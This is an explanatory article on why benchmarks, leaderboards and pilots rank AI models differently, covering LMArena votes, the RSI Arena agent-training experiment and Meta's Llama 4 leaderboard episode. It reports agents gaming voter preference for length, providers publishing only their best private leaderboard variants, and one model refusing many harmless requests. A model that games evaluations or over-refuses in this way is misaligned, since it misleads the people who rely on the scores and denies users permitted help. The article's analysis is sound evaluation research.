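# Why the same AI model can receive different verdicts from an internal benchmark, a public leaderboard and a user pilot

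## Three ways of testing a model, and how they can rank it differently

Evaluating an AI model means giving it tasks, scoring its output and drawing a conclusion from the scores. Developers do this before they release a model, and companies do it before they buy one. Three forms are common for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. An internal benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the organisation that builds or buys the model chooses and runs itself. A public leaderboard is a ranking of many models that a third party publishes. In a user pilot, a limited group of real users works with the model before anyone makes a wider decision about it.

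The same model can lead its developer's benchmark, rank halfway down a public leaderboard and disappoint users in a pilot, and all three results can be correct. A verdict is the conclusion someone draws from an evaluation, such as "best available" or "not worth buying". It depends on two choices that the score alone does not show, the construct and the task distribution. The construct is the quality the evaluator sets out to measure, such as medical knowledge, user satisfaction or time saved. The task distribution is which kinds of task the evaluation includes and how often each occurs.

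### Who runs each evaluation, and what it decides

Internal benchmarks are easy to repeat. A developer assembles, say, a few thousand exam questions or programming exercises, runs each new version of the model through them and counts the answers that match a key or pass an automatic check. The tasks come from old exams, published datasets or the company's own records. The developer usually uses the results to decide whether to release the new version. A buyer can run the same kind of test with its own material. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, is meant for deployers, developers and third-party evaluators. It recommends automated benchmarks mainly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, and says they cannot meet every objective. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)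 reports that in August 2026 the agency also published a draft method for organisations that want to build an assessment around their own needs.

Every automated test needs a harness, the software that gives the model prompts and tools and extracts its answers. The same model can score differently under two harnesses if, for instance, one shows it a few solved examples before each question and the other shows none.

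Some leaderboards rank models by test scores. Their operators run many models through the same published tests and sometimes average the results into a composite index. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of one of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Success on such a leaderboard means the same thing as success on its underlying tests.

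Other leaderboards rank models by preference votes. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Operators turn these votes into ratings, commonly Bradley–Terry ratings, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts the share of votes each would win against the other. They sometimes also correct for the length and formatting of answers, which is called style control. The mix of tasks depends on what visitors type. Buyers mostly use both kinds of leaderboard to narrow a long list of candidates to a few worth trying.

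In a pilot, a company deciding whether to adopt a model, or a developer deciding whether to ship it, gives it to some users to try in their everyday work. The organisers can measure success by asking users for ratings. In the user study behind *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people held 776 ten-minute conversations with seven audio models and then scored them on a six-point scale for qualities such as understanding and naturalness. Organisers can also measure hours saved or support tickets closed, but they then need a comparison. A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to use the model or go without it, so that keen volunteers do not all end up in one group. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a new version of a live product and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

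Researchers seldom combine technical tests with evaluation centred on people. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included evaluation centred on people, and 15% did both.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

One test can support some inferences and not others, which is a problem for anyone asking which of these evaluations is the valid one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) made this point when discussing traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed standard of measurement: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

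In their example, psychologist A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while psychologist B also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not, so each has to validate the test for his own definition. Almost the same disagreement arises in AI when a research lead and the head of a support desk mean different things by "a good model".

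Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity concerns what scores mean and the actions people base on them. He described two threats to it. In construct under-representation, the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. A set of exam questions, for example, under-represents the work of a support desk, where customers often leave out relevant facts. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that quality affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge is written in such difficult prose that poor readers who know the subject lose marks. Similarly, a vote between two answers can reflect pleasant formatting as well as correctness.

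In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane proposes writing out the argument from test response to decision and then checking each step. The argument for releasing a model that scores 83% on an internal benchmark might be that the problems resemble what users will ask, the scoring rule catches wrong answers, the model being released is the one that was tested, and 83% is better than what users manage now. A pilot can show that users ask for different things, or that they already do at least as well without the model, without changing the benchmark score.

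In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking to computer science. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. Their clearest example is American healthcare software that selects patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that patients who cost more have greater needs. But patients with poorer access to care cost less than others with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, fewer than racial disparities in health would lead one to expect. Accurate cost predictions could therefore still lead to wrong conclusions about need.

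Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. They argue that researchers who seem to disagree about formulas for fairness actually disagree about what fairness is. Similarly, a leaderboard's defender and a pilot's manager may agree about every number but disagree about what makes a model good.

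For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured its intended quality. Most (78.2%) defined that quality, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as definitions of words like "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 31.2% of the articles compared the results with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

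Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark builders first define the quality they want to measure, sample tasks to represent it, and study the errors that models make. Their discussion of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, illustrates how a benchmark's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it. They judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when someone extends the result to "logical reasoning".

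The percentages are approximate. On the 46 articles that two people coded independently, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which most resemble an internal benchmark.

Desai and colleagues tested benchmark labels against data by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. They used rank correlation, written ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two evaluations agree on the order of the same models. With no ties, Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Two evaluations can have a high ρ and still disagree on which model is best. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in swapping first and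 second place, ρ is 0.9.

They found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another model) predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. So two evaluations of "reasoning" may rank models differently because their builders collect and mark answers in different ways, regardless of what the questions are about.

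### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B are tested on closed problems with one right answer, open questions, and tickets from a company's support desk. Model A succeeds on 90% of the closed problems, 60% of the open questions and 50% of the tickets. Model B succeeds on 80%, 70% and 55%. Each model's overall score is the average of its three success rates, weighted by how often each kind of task occurs.

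| Evaluation (invented) | Closed / open / tickets, % of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark | 80 / 10 / 10 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| Public leaderboard | 20 / 70 / 10 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
| User pilot | 10 / 20 / 70 | 56.0 | 60.5 |

Model A's 83.0, for instance, is 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 50. The models and the definition of success are the same in every row. A leads B by 10 points on closed problems but trails by 10 on open questions and 5 on tickets, so A scores higher overall only when the share of closed problems exceeds the share of open questions plus half the share of tickets.

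The pilot can also compare the models with staff working without one, whereas the other evaluations, such as a leaderboard, compare only models. Suppose that those staff succeed at 62% of the same work, and that the company wants the model to do the work in their place. B beats A, but both succeed less often than the staff, so the verdict is to adopt neither.

Votes on LMArena show how the task mix affects a real ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests concerned programming and software development. When the researchers ranked the models separately for each topic, the rank correlation with the overall ranking ranged from above 0.93, for topics such as home maintenance, down to 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models from Anthropic was in the overall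 top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A firm that wanted help with data and shortlisted models from the top of the overall ranking would have missed them.

Another model, minimax-m1, ranked 19th overall and first in maths. Some of this spread is presumably noise, since a single topic has far fewer votes than the overall ranking, but minimax-m1 won 138 times and lost 30 in maths, which is hard to explain by luck.

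The ranking can also change when the tasks stay the same but the definition of success changes. Suppose both invented models answer the same 100 support tickets. If success means a correct resolution, A scores 50 and B scores 55. The finance department counts only correct resolutions that a member of staff can check in under five minutes. A writes short answers, and 45 of its 50 correct resolutions pass. B writes long ones, and only 35 of its 55 pass, so A now leads by ten points. Changing the weights of the tasks cannot reconcile the two results, because the tasks are the same, so the company has to decide which kind of success it wants to measure.

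Recomputing both evaluations with the same mix of tasks can help tell the two sources of disagreement apart. If the disagreement disappears, the difference in task mix caused it. If it remains, the evaluators were probably counting different things as success, or there was a simpler error. This method requires scores for each kind of task, not just a published total.

Preference and correctness also differ on LMArena. Jung and colleagues looked at maths requests with a definite answer. When only one of the two models was right, voters picked it 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still named a winner in 56% of cases, which suggests that they were also judging the explanation. The researchers used two other language models to mark the answers and kept only the cases where those two agreed, so the 74% has some error. It is still well below 100%, and a developer who scored the same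 answers against a key would be measuring correctness rather than preference.

### Plainer causes to rule out first

Apart from differences in constructs and task mixes, evaluations can disagree because they didn't test the same model. Developers update models, sometimes without changing the name, and a leaderboard entry may be a variant that customers never get. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts a finding by Singh and colleagues that some providers privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. This inflates the score even if every vote is honest, because the top variant's score is partly due to luck.

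Settings can matter as much as versions. Desai and colleagues, who gave models no worked examples, compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study that gave some before each question. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average ρ of 0.74. On four others, where a model had to write out an answer that matched a label exactly, the average fell to 0.25, probably because the models formatted their answers differently. These averages are rough because the two studies had only three models in common, and with three models and no ties, ρ can take just four values. Readers can easily check for differences in versions and settings by asking each evaluator which version they ran, on what date, and with which prompts and tools.

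Sampling noise can also affect how models rank. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 introduction to its guide AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to buy a model.

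The invented pilot shows how much the number of tasks matters. Suppose each model had worked on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference between 56.0% and 60.5% is then √(0.56 × 0.44/100 + 0.605 × 0.395/100), or about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5-point gap. B's lead would be little evidence that it is the better model. Each model would need roughly 920 tasks before a gap of that size passed the usual 95% threshold. A pilot with a few dozen users can easily contradict a leaderboard by chance.

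Finally, the test items may be flawed. An answer key can be wrong, a question can have two defensible answers, and a checking program can reject a correct solution. Wrong keys tend to lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model more often gives the right answer and is marked wrong for it. Near the top of a benchmark, where the best models miss only a few questions, a few flawed items can determine the ranking. NIST's statistical method estimates how difficult each question was for the models tested (22 in the published analysis), so evaluators can inspect the questions with unusual estimates by hand.

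Contaminated test items, which appeared in a model's training data, make the model look better than it is. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written GSM8K-style problems than on the originals.

Vote-based leaderboards also contain weak items. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 requests in the LMArena data that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters named a winner in 79% of those cases even though the answers often barely differed. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. Anyone with access to the individual votes can delete such items, recompute the ranking and check whether the disagreement depended on them.

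## Ten models tested three ways: the RSI Arena experiment of October 2026

When evaluations of a commercial model disagree, they often differ in version, settings, tasks and scoring, and outsiders can seldom tell which difference mattered. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this uncertainty. Ten AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by running commands and writing programs, each built a chat assistant from the same starting model and ran their own tests on it. The organisers then ran the finished assistants on 20 benchmarks and put them before human voters. Each assistant had the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same system prompt both times, so a change of version cannot explain why the benchmarks and the voters disagreed.

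### How the agents built and chose their models

The experiment started from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B Base, which NVIDIA had trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Its answers ran on without end because NVIDIA had never trained the marker that closes a turn. Developers turn such a base model into an assistant by post-training, in which they train it to imitate good example answers and often also train it on pairs of better and worse answers. NVIDIA had also released a post-trained version, NVIDIA Instruct, which the organisers used as a reference with its reasoning mode switched off.

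The agents included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each had up to six days, from September 29 to October 5, with 1,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and $300 for its own model calls. People kept the computers running but chose no data and wrote no training code. Huang and colleagues name each model after the agent that trained it, so the one Gemini 3.8 Flash produced is the Gemini-trained model.

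The agents saved versions of their models, known as checkpoints, as they worked, and each nominated one as its entry. They wrote their own tests to choose among the checkpoints. These tests, which ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions, are the experiment's internal benchmarks. The agents knew that the organisers would judge the final models on unseen data and with human evaluators. Their instructions named no target benchmark and did not mention safety.

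Of the organisers' 20 benchmarks, 16 covered capabilities such as scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming, and four covered safety. For the human part, the organisers built a Human Arena, a small vote-based leaderboard modelled on Chatbot Arena. The voters were people online and visitors to COLM 2026, a conference on language models in San Francisco. They could also vote "both are bad". The arena only partly resembles a user pilot, because the visitors did not need the answers for any work.

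The organisers accepted 1,291 of the arena's 1,685 votes. The rejected votes included those from people who had not had time to read both answers. Voters passed 100 of 102 hidden checks in which one answer was off-topic. The ratings are based on 795 votes because the organisers left out conversations in which the models could search the web.

### From scores and votes to comparable numbers

A score of 46 can be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. Huang and colleagues therefore convert each score into a share of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct:

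progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (Instruct's score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6, the Astra-trained model 46.0 and NVIDIA Instruct 66.0. The Astra-trained model gained 31.4 of the 51.4 points between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, or 61% of the gap. A model's overall progress is the median of these percentages across the 12 of 16 capability benchmarks where the gap exceeds 10 points. The percentage is not meaningful on the other four, where the gap is small or negative. On one of them the gap is only 3.2 points, so a one-point gain would count as 31% progress.

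The votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each assistant one rating. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models whose answers do not differ in style, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

With equal ratings, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%. The fitting program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie or "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Because every model has a single rating, the method can also compare two models that were rarely paired, using their results against shared opponents.

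Style control adds more terms to the same equation. Its full form is

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and one unit of r equals 400 rating points. Each z is a difference between the two answers, in length, headers, list items or passages in bold. Each γ says how strongly that difference sways voters, and the program estimates it from the votes together with the ratings. If people tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the γ for length grows, and the ratings no longer have to account for those votes. The adjusted rating predicts what would happen if both answers had the same length and formatting.

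LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method for Chatbot Arena in August 2024. The leaderboard has shown adjusted ratings by default since May 2025, the month after the dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why the length term is a proportion, (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length). An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is about as long as one of 500, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

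### Three models followed through the tests

The table gives the first-stage results, ordered by the voters' rating with style control. The last column is the score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. A lower score is safer.

| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | Rating, no style control | Rating, style control | Median answer (tokens) | StrongREJECT |
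|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,161 | 1,095 | 519 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,043 | 1,038 | 454 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 992 | 1,025 | 335 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,064 | 1,024 | 523 | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 983 | 1,002 | 342 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 962 | 982 | 394 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 967 | 981 | 358 | 43.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 913 | 938 | 269 | 31.4 |
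| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 936 | 934 | 326 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 796 | 887 | 61 | 12.2 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | 100% | 1,182 | 1,094 | – | 1.0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 of the 144 hours, with 981 of its 1,000 GPU-hours unused. Its final model had just answered 59 of the 60 questions on the agent's own test correctly: 29 of 30 school maths problems, all 20 programming exercises and all 10 checks on following instructions. On the organisers' benchmarks, the model covered 41% of the gap to NVIDIA Instruct and ranked seventh of ten. It also came seventh with the voters, so the two outside evaluations agreed with each other but not with the agent's own test.

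The score of 59 out of 60 was correct, but the questions were too easy to show how much room for improvement remained, so they were a poor basis for deciding to stop. Progress also varied widely around the median of 41%. The published scores work out at 103% progress on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 2% on HMMT, a mathematics competition. In the later stage, the agent reported 100 out of 100 on its old items but 7 out of 15 on hard prompts from real conversations.

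The Muse-trained model scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, another mathematics competition, while NVIDIA Instruct scored 21.7 and the next-best agent model 20.0. Arena voters ranked it eighth, or ninth without style control. Muse Spark had trained it on long worked solutions, and its correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The benchmark allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, but the arena allowed only 2,048 and hid the reasoning from voters. In 8.6% of the model's arena answers, the reasoning used up the limit, and the software cut it off and requested a final answer. Part of the disagreement so comes from the harness. A higher limit might have improved the model's ranking, though visitors would have waited longer for each reply.

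The DeepSeek-trained model gave very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens and 21% under 150 characters. That did little harm on benchmarks that need only a letter or a number, and its progress of 41% matched the Gemini-trained model's. But voters ranked it last, 171 points below the Gemini-trained model without style control and 94 points below with it. Those gaps correspond to expected vote shares of 73% and 63% for the Gemini-trained model.

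The 95% intervals on most of the agent models' ratings extend about 45 points either way, so the rankings from sixth to ninth could easily change with another few hundred votes. The gap between the Astra-trained model (1,040 to 1,154) and the DeepSeek-trained one (815 to 952) is much larger than that uncertainty.

### Which benchmarks agreed with the voters

Across the ten models, the rank correlation between benchmark progress and the voters' rating was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. The largest differences between the two rankings were a few places in either direction. For instance, the MiniMax-trained model ranked second on the benchmarks and fifth among voters.

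Individual benchmarks varied far more. WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests, had a correlation of ρ = 0.95 with the ratings without style control. Its ranking differs from the voters' only in the order of four pairs of adjacent models. The correlation was 0.10 for AIME and −0.30 for HMMT. Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each evaluation measures. A typical benchmark tests a single skill and requires the answer in a set form, whereas the visitors judged whole answers to their own questions and preferred complete, detailed ones. A model that reasons for a long time before giving a short final answer can do better on the benchmark but worse with the visitors.

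The WildBench result fits that explanation, but WildBench and the arena also have overlapping task distributions, besides both evaluating whole answers. WildBench takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the arena offered visitors a bank of questions drawn mostly from the same collection.

AI judges may also share the voters' taste for length. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. If WildBench tracks voters partly through length, its agreement with them should weaken once style control removes some of that effect. The correlation does fall, to ρ = 0.88 with the adjusted ratings, but the drop is small for a sample of ten models. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate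 with more concrete measures of alignment, which is another reason for caution about them.

Ten models is also a small sample, so a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results for AIME and HMMT are therefore compatible with no relationship, and the negative correlation for HMMT is not evidence that voters dislike mathematical ability. Even the overall correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. AIME has only 30 questions, and three of the ten models scored zero on it.

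### Low scores caused by answer format

A benchmark score can depend more on how a model formats its answers than on what it knows. GPQA Diamond accepts an answer only if its last line has the form "Answer: X". The organisers ran 198 questions with the options in eight different orders, for 1,584 answers per model. The Step-trained model left out the required line in 1,504 of them and scored 2.3%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. That score represents about 36 correct answers. Only 80 answers had the required line, so about 45% of the answers that could be scored were correct. This is close to the best agent model's overall score of 48.3%, though the questions behind those 80 answers may have been easier than average.

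The Muse-trained model omitted the line 1,335 times, often because it had not finished reasoning, and scored 10.3. The GLM-trained model left out a required prefix in 400 of 485 answers on MRCR, a test of finding passages in very long conversations. It scored 2.6, below the untrained base model's 4.4. After further training it scored 17.4.

In Messick's terms, format is construct-irrelevant if the aim is to measure scientific knowledge. Format might be relevant to a company that feeds a model's answers into other software, since a missing line would make its program fail, as it did the benchmark's. A person reading the answer in the arena would hardly notice the missing line.

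Format failures also affect the correlations. GPQA had a fairly high correlation with the voters, at 0.77. But its three lowest-scoring models were also the voters' three lowest, and two of them scored low largely because of the missing line. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect whether a model finished its answers properly rather than its scientific knowledge.

### How much answer length and formatting counted

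Voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the 999 contests that had a winner and answers of different lengths. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The fitted equation also linked votes to formatting, with coefficients of 0.29 for list items and 0.22 for bold passages, compared with 0.17 for length. Headers had no visible effect. In an otherwise even contest, a one-standard-deviation increase in list items raises the expected vote share from 50% to about 57%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length raises it to 54%.

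The coefficient for length looks surprisingly small next to that 72%. One reason is that longer answers usually contain more lists and more bold text, so the equation divides their combined effect among four terms. Another is that some models consistently write longer or shorter answers than others. If one model's answers are always short and always lose, a low rating for that model can explain the losses as well as length can. The 95% interval on the length coefficient runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so these votes alone do not establish that length has an effect of its own.

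Style control reduced the spread between the best and worst agent models from 365 points to 208. It raised the DeepSeek-trained model by 91 points. It lowered NVIDIA Instruct by 88 and the Astra-trained model by 66, which left those two level at the top. Median answer length still correlated with the ratings at 0.72 after the adjustment, compared with 0.78 before it. Either the adjustment is incomplete or the models that write more also write better answers, and the votes are not enough to determine which.

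The length effect also appears among more typical users than conference visitors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analysed votes from registered users of the company's chat application around the world, who were asked to compare two answers during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI also found that Claude models with extended reasoning had no consistent advantage over the same models without it. The extra reasoning helped on hard requests, but these were rare, which makes the Muse-trained model's low rating less surprising.

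### Safety problems that capability scores and votes missed

The Grok-trained model came second with voters and fourth in benchmark progress, so either result could have supported a decision to release it. On StrongREJECT, where higher scores are worse, it scored 34.4, about twice the base model's 16.9. The Gemini-trained and Muse-trained models also did worse than the base model, scoring 43.6 and 31.4. These three refused between 54% and 64% of harmful requests, whereas NVIDIA Instruct refused 99%. Asking a model for advice or an explanation doesn't show how it would respond to a dangerous request, and neither does a mathematics benchmark.

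*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a sharper conflict in answers to clinical questions. Bradley–Terry preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of the marking scheme, and the winning answers were again longer than the losing ones.

The safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results. The Astra-trained model had a safe score of 1.2 on StrongREJECT but the highest risk of all ten on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts about national security and public safety (57.3, against 48.5 for NVIDIA Instruct). The Step-trained model had the lowest FORTRESS risk, but it also refused 22.8% of harmless requests, whereas NVIDIA Instruct refused 2.4%. A model can therefore do well on a single safety score by declining to help. Nobody had told the agents that safety would count, so these scores are weak evidence of what the agents could have achieved on safety.

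### What changed after the agents saw the votes

From October 10 to 13, each agent had three more days and 500 GPU-hours. Each also had a record of 213 to 276 contests involving its own model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. The organisers did not tell the agents that voters preferred longer answers. One agent worked this out and called length "the only lever". Another chose its training prompts with an automatic scorer that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

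Huang and colleagues then reran the same benchmarks and opened a second arena. It did not match old models against new ones, so the researchers measured change by each model's rating gap with NVIDIA Instruct, the only model in both arenas. With style control, eight of the ten models narrowed that gap, and the median gain was 28 points. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 percentage points. These changes were unrelated to the changes in voters' ratings (ρ = −0.19).

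The DeepSeek-trained model improved most with voters. Its agent added the winning answers from its contests to the training data, repeated 60 times, and rewrote the system prompt. The median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35, while benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Without style control, the gain with voters would be 305 points instead of 172, so by this equation style accounts for a little under half of the 305 points.

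The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress. Much of that loss again came from formatting, since 1,435 of its GPQA answers lacked the required line, up from 80. The model also gave much more harmful help, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had trained it on the model's own answers to public prompts, not on the votes. One of the three largest gains therefore came without direct training on human feedback. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that received three extra days but no votes.

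The count of eight out of ten is also sensitive to error in a single rating. All ten distances depend on NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the first arena, which the model joined only on the third day, and the 95% interval for that rating ran from 990 to 1,200. Three of the eight gains were 10 points or less, so they would become losses if the first arena had overrated NVIDIA Instruct by 11 points. Such an error would not affect the correlation of −0.19, because it would shift all ten changes by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. With only ten models, though, that correlation is still compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

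Benchmark progress and the style-controlled ratings correlated at 0.30 in the second stage, down from 0.72. A drop of this size could arise by chance with ten models, and the MiniMax-trained model's missing answer lines contributed to it. The drop is therefore not enough to conclude that training on votes made the two measures diverge.

### Whether a preference for length is a bias

Style control corrects an error if people choose long answers because they look thorough, but it removes part of the quality the vote should measure if people choose them because they contain more of what was needed. An adjustment based on the number of tokens does not separate useful information from padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar distinction by splitting an answer's quality into "desirability", which does not depend on length, and "information mass",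 which does.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) provides good evidence that short answers can leave out things that matter. It tested the effect of giving an assistant a stored note that its user prefers brief replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. Most of the loss came from the shorter length itself. The share of optional items fell much further in proportion, from 45% to 23%, so a good part of what disappeared was dispensable.

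Readers also seem to differ in how long they want answers to be, and to be aware of their preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Those whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more, which looks more like a real preference than a reflex. But the weight the same people gave to qualities such as factuality and helpfulness in an earlier survey about what mattered to them did not predict how much they rewarded length.

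Some of the effect is probably still superficial. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's voting site, notes that some visitors may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or layout. Huang and colleagues filtered out the fastest votes, which helps, but voters who had time to read an answer did not necessarily check it. Their adjustment also leaves out other features of style, such as how positive an answer sounds, for which Arena has developed a separate control.

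Voters who know the subject can judge much more than style. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order with an average ρ of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for scores based on a detailed marking scheme. A weak match between votes and a checklist therefore doesn't prove that the voters are wrong. However, conference visitors asking about anything they like may not have the same skill, and the pooled rating averages out differences between individual voters.

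Answer length alone does not explain the results of the second stage of RSI Arena. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The Astra-trained model's median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, yet the model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct after style control. The Kimi-trained model wrote longer answers and lost 13 points. However, voters responded more strongly to length in the second arena than in the first, with a coefficient of 0.39 compared with 0.17.

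The Astra-trained model and NVIDIA Instruct were level after style control, but in a short extra round with real, unadjusted answers, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 contests against the Astra-trained model and lost 18, with 8 undecided. That result matters to a company choosing between the two as they stand, because its users will see the answers with their actual length and formatting. The adjusted rating is more useful to a developer who can easily change a model's style.

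Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate length from the quality that often comes with it, such as a worked explanation in answer to a reasoning question. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. One such trial could show voters the same facts at two lengths to measure how much length alone affects their votes. It could then show them two answers of equal length, one missing an important fact, to test whether they notice the omission.

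## Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025: a leaderboard place earned by an unreleased version

In the RSI Arena experiment, voters judged the same ten models that the organisers ran on the benchmarks. But voters on LMArena, the vote-based leaderboard now known as Arena, judged a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta never released. That version reached second place. A week after the launch, the version that people could download ranked 32nd.

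### A week in April 2025

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model, Llama 4 Scout, on April 5, 2025, and let anyone download their weights. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. The download page, Meta's *Llama 4*, lists the company's own results for Maverick: 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, 69.8 on GPQA Diamond and 43.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Meta gave the model no worked examples and averaged repeated runs on the tests whose scores vary most.

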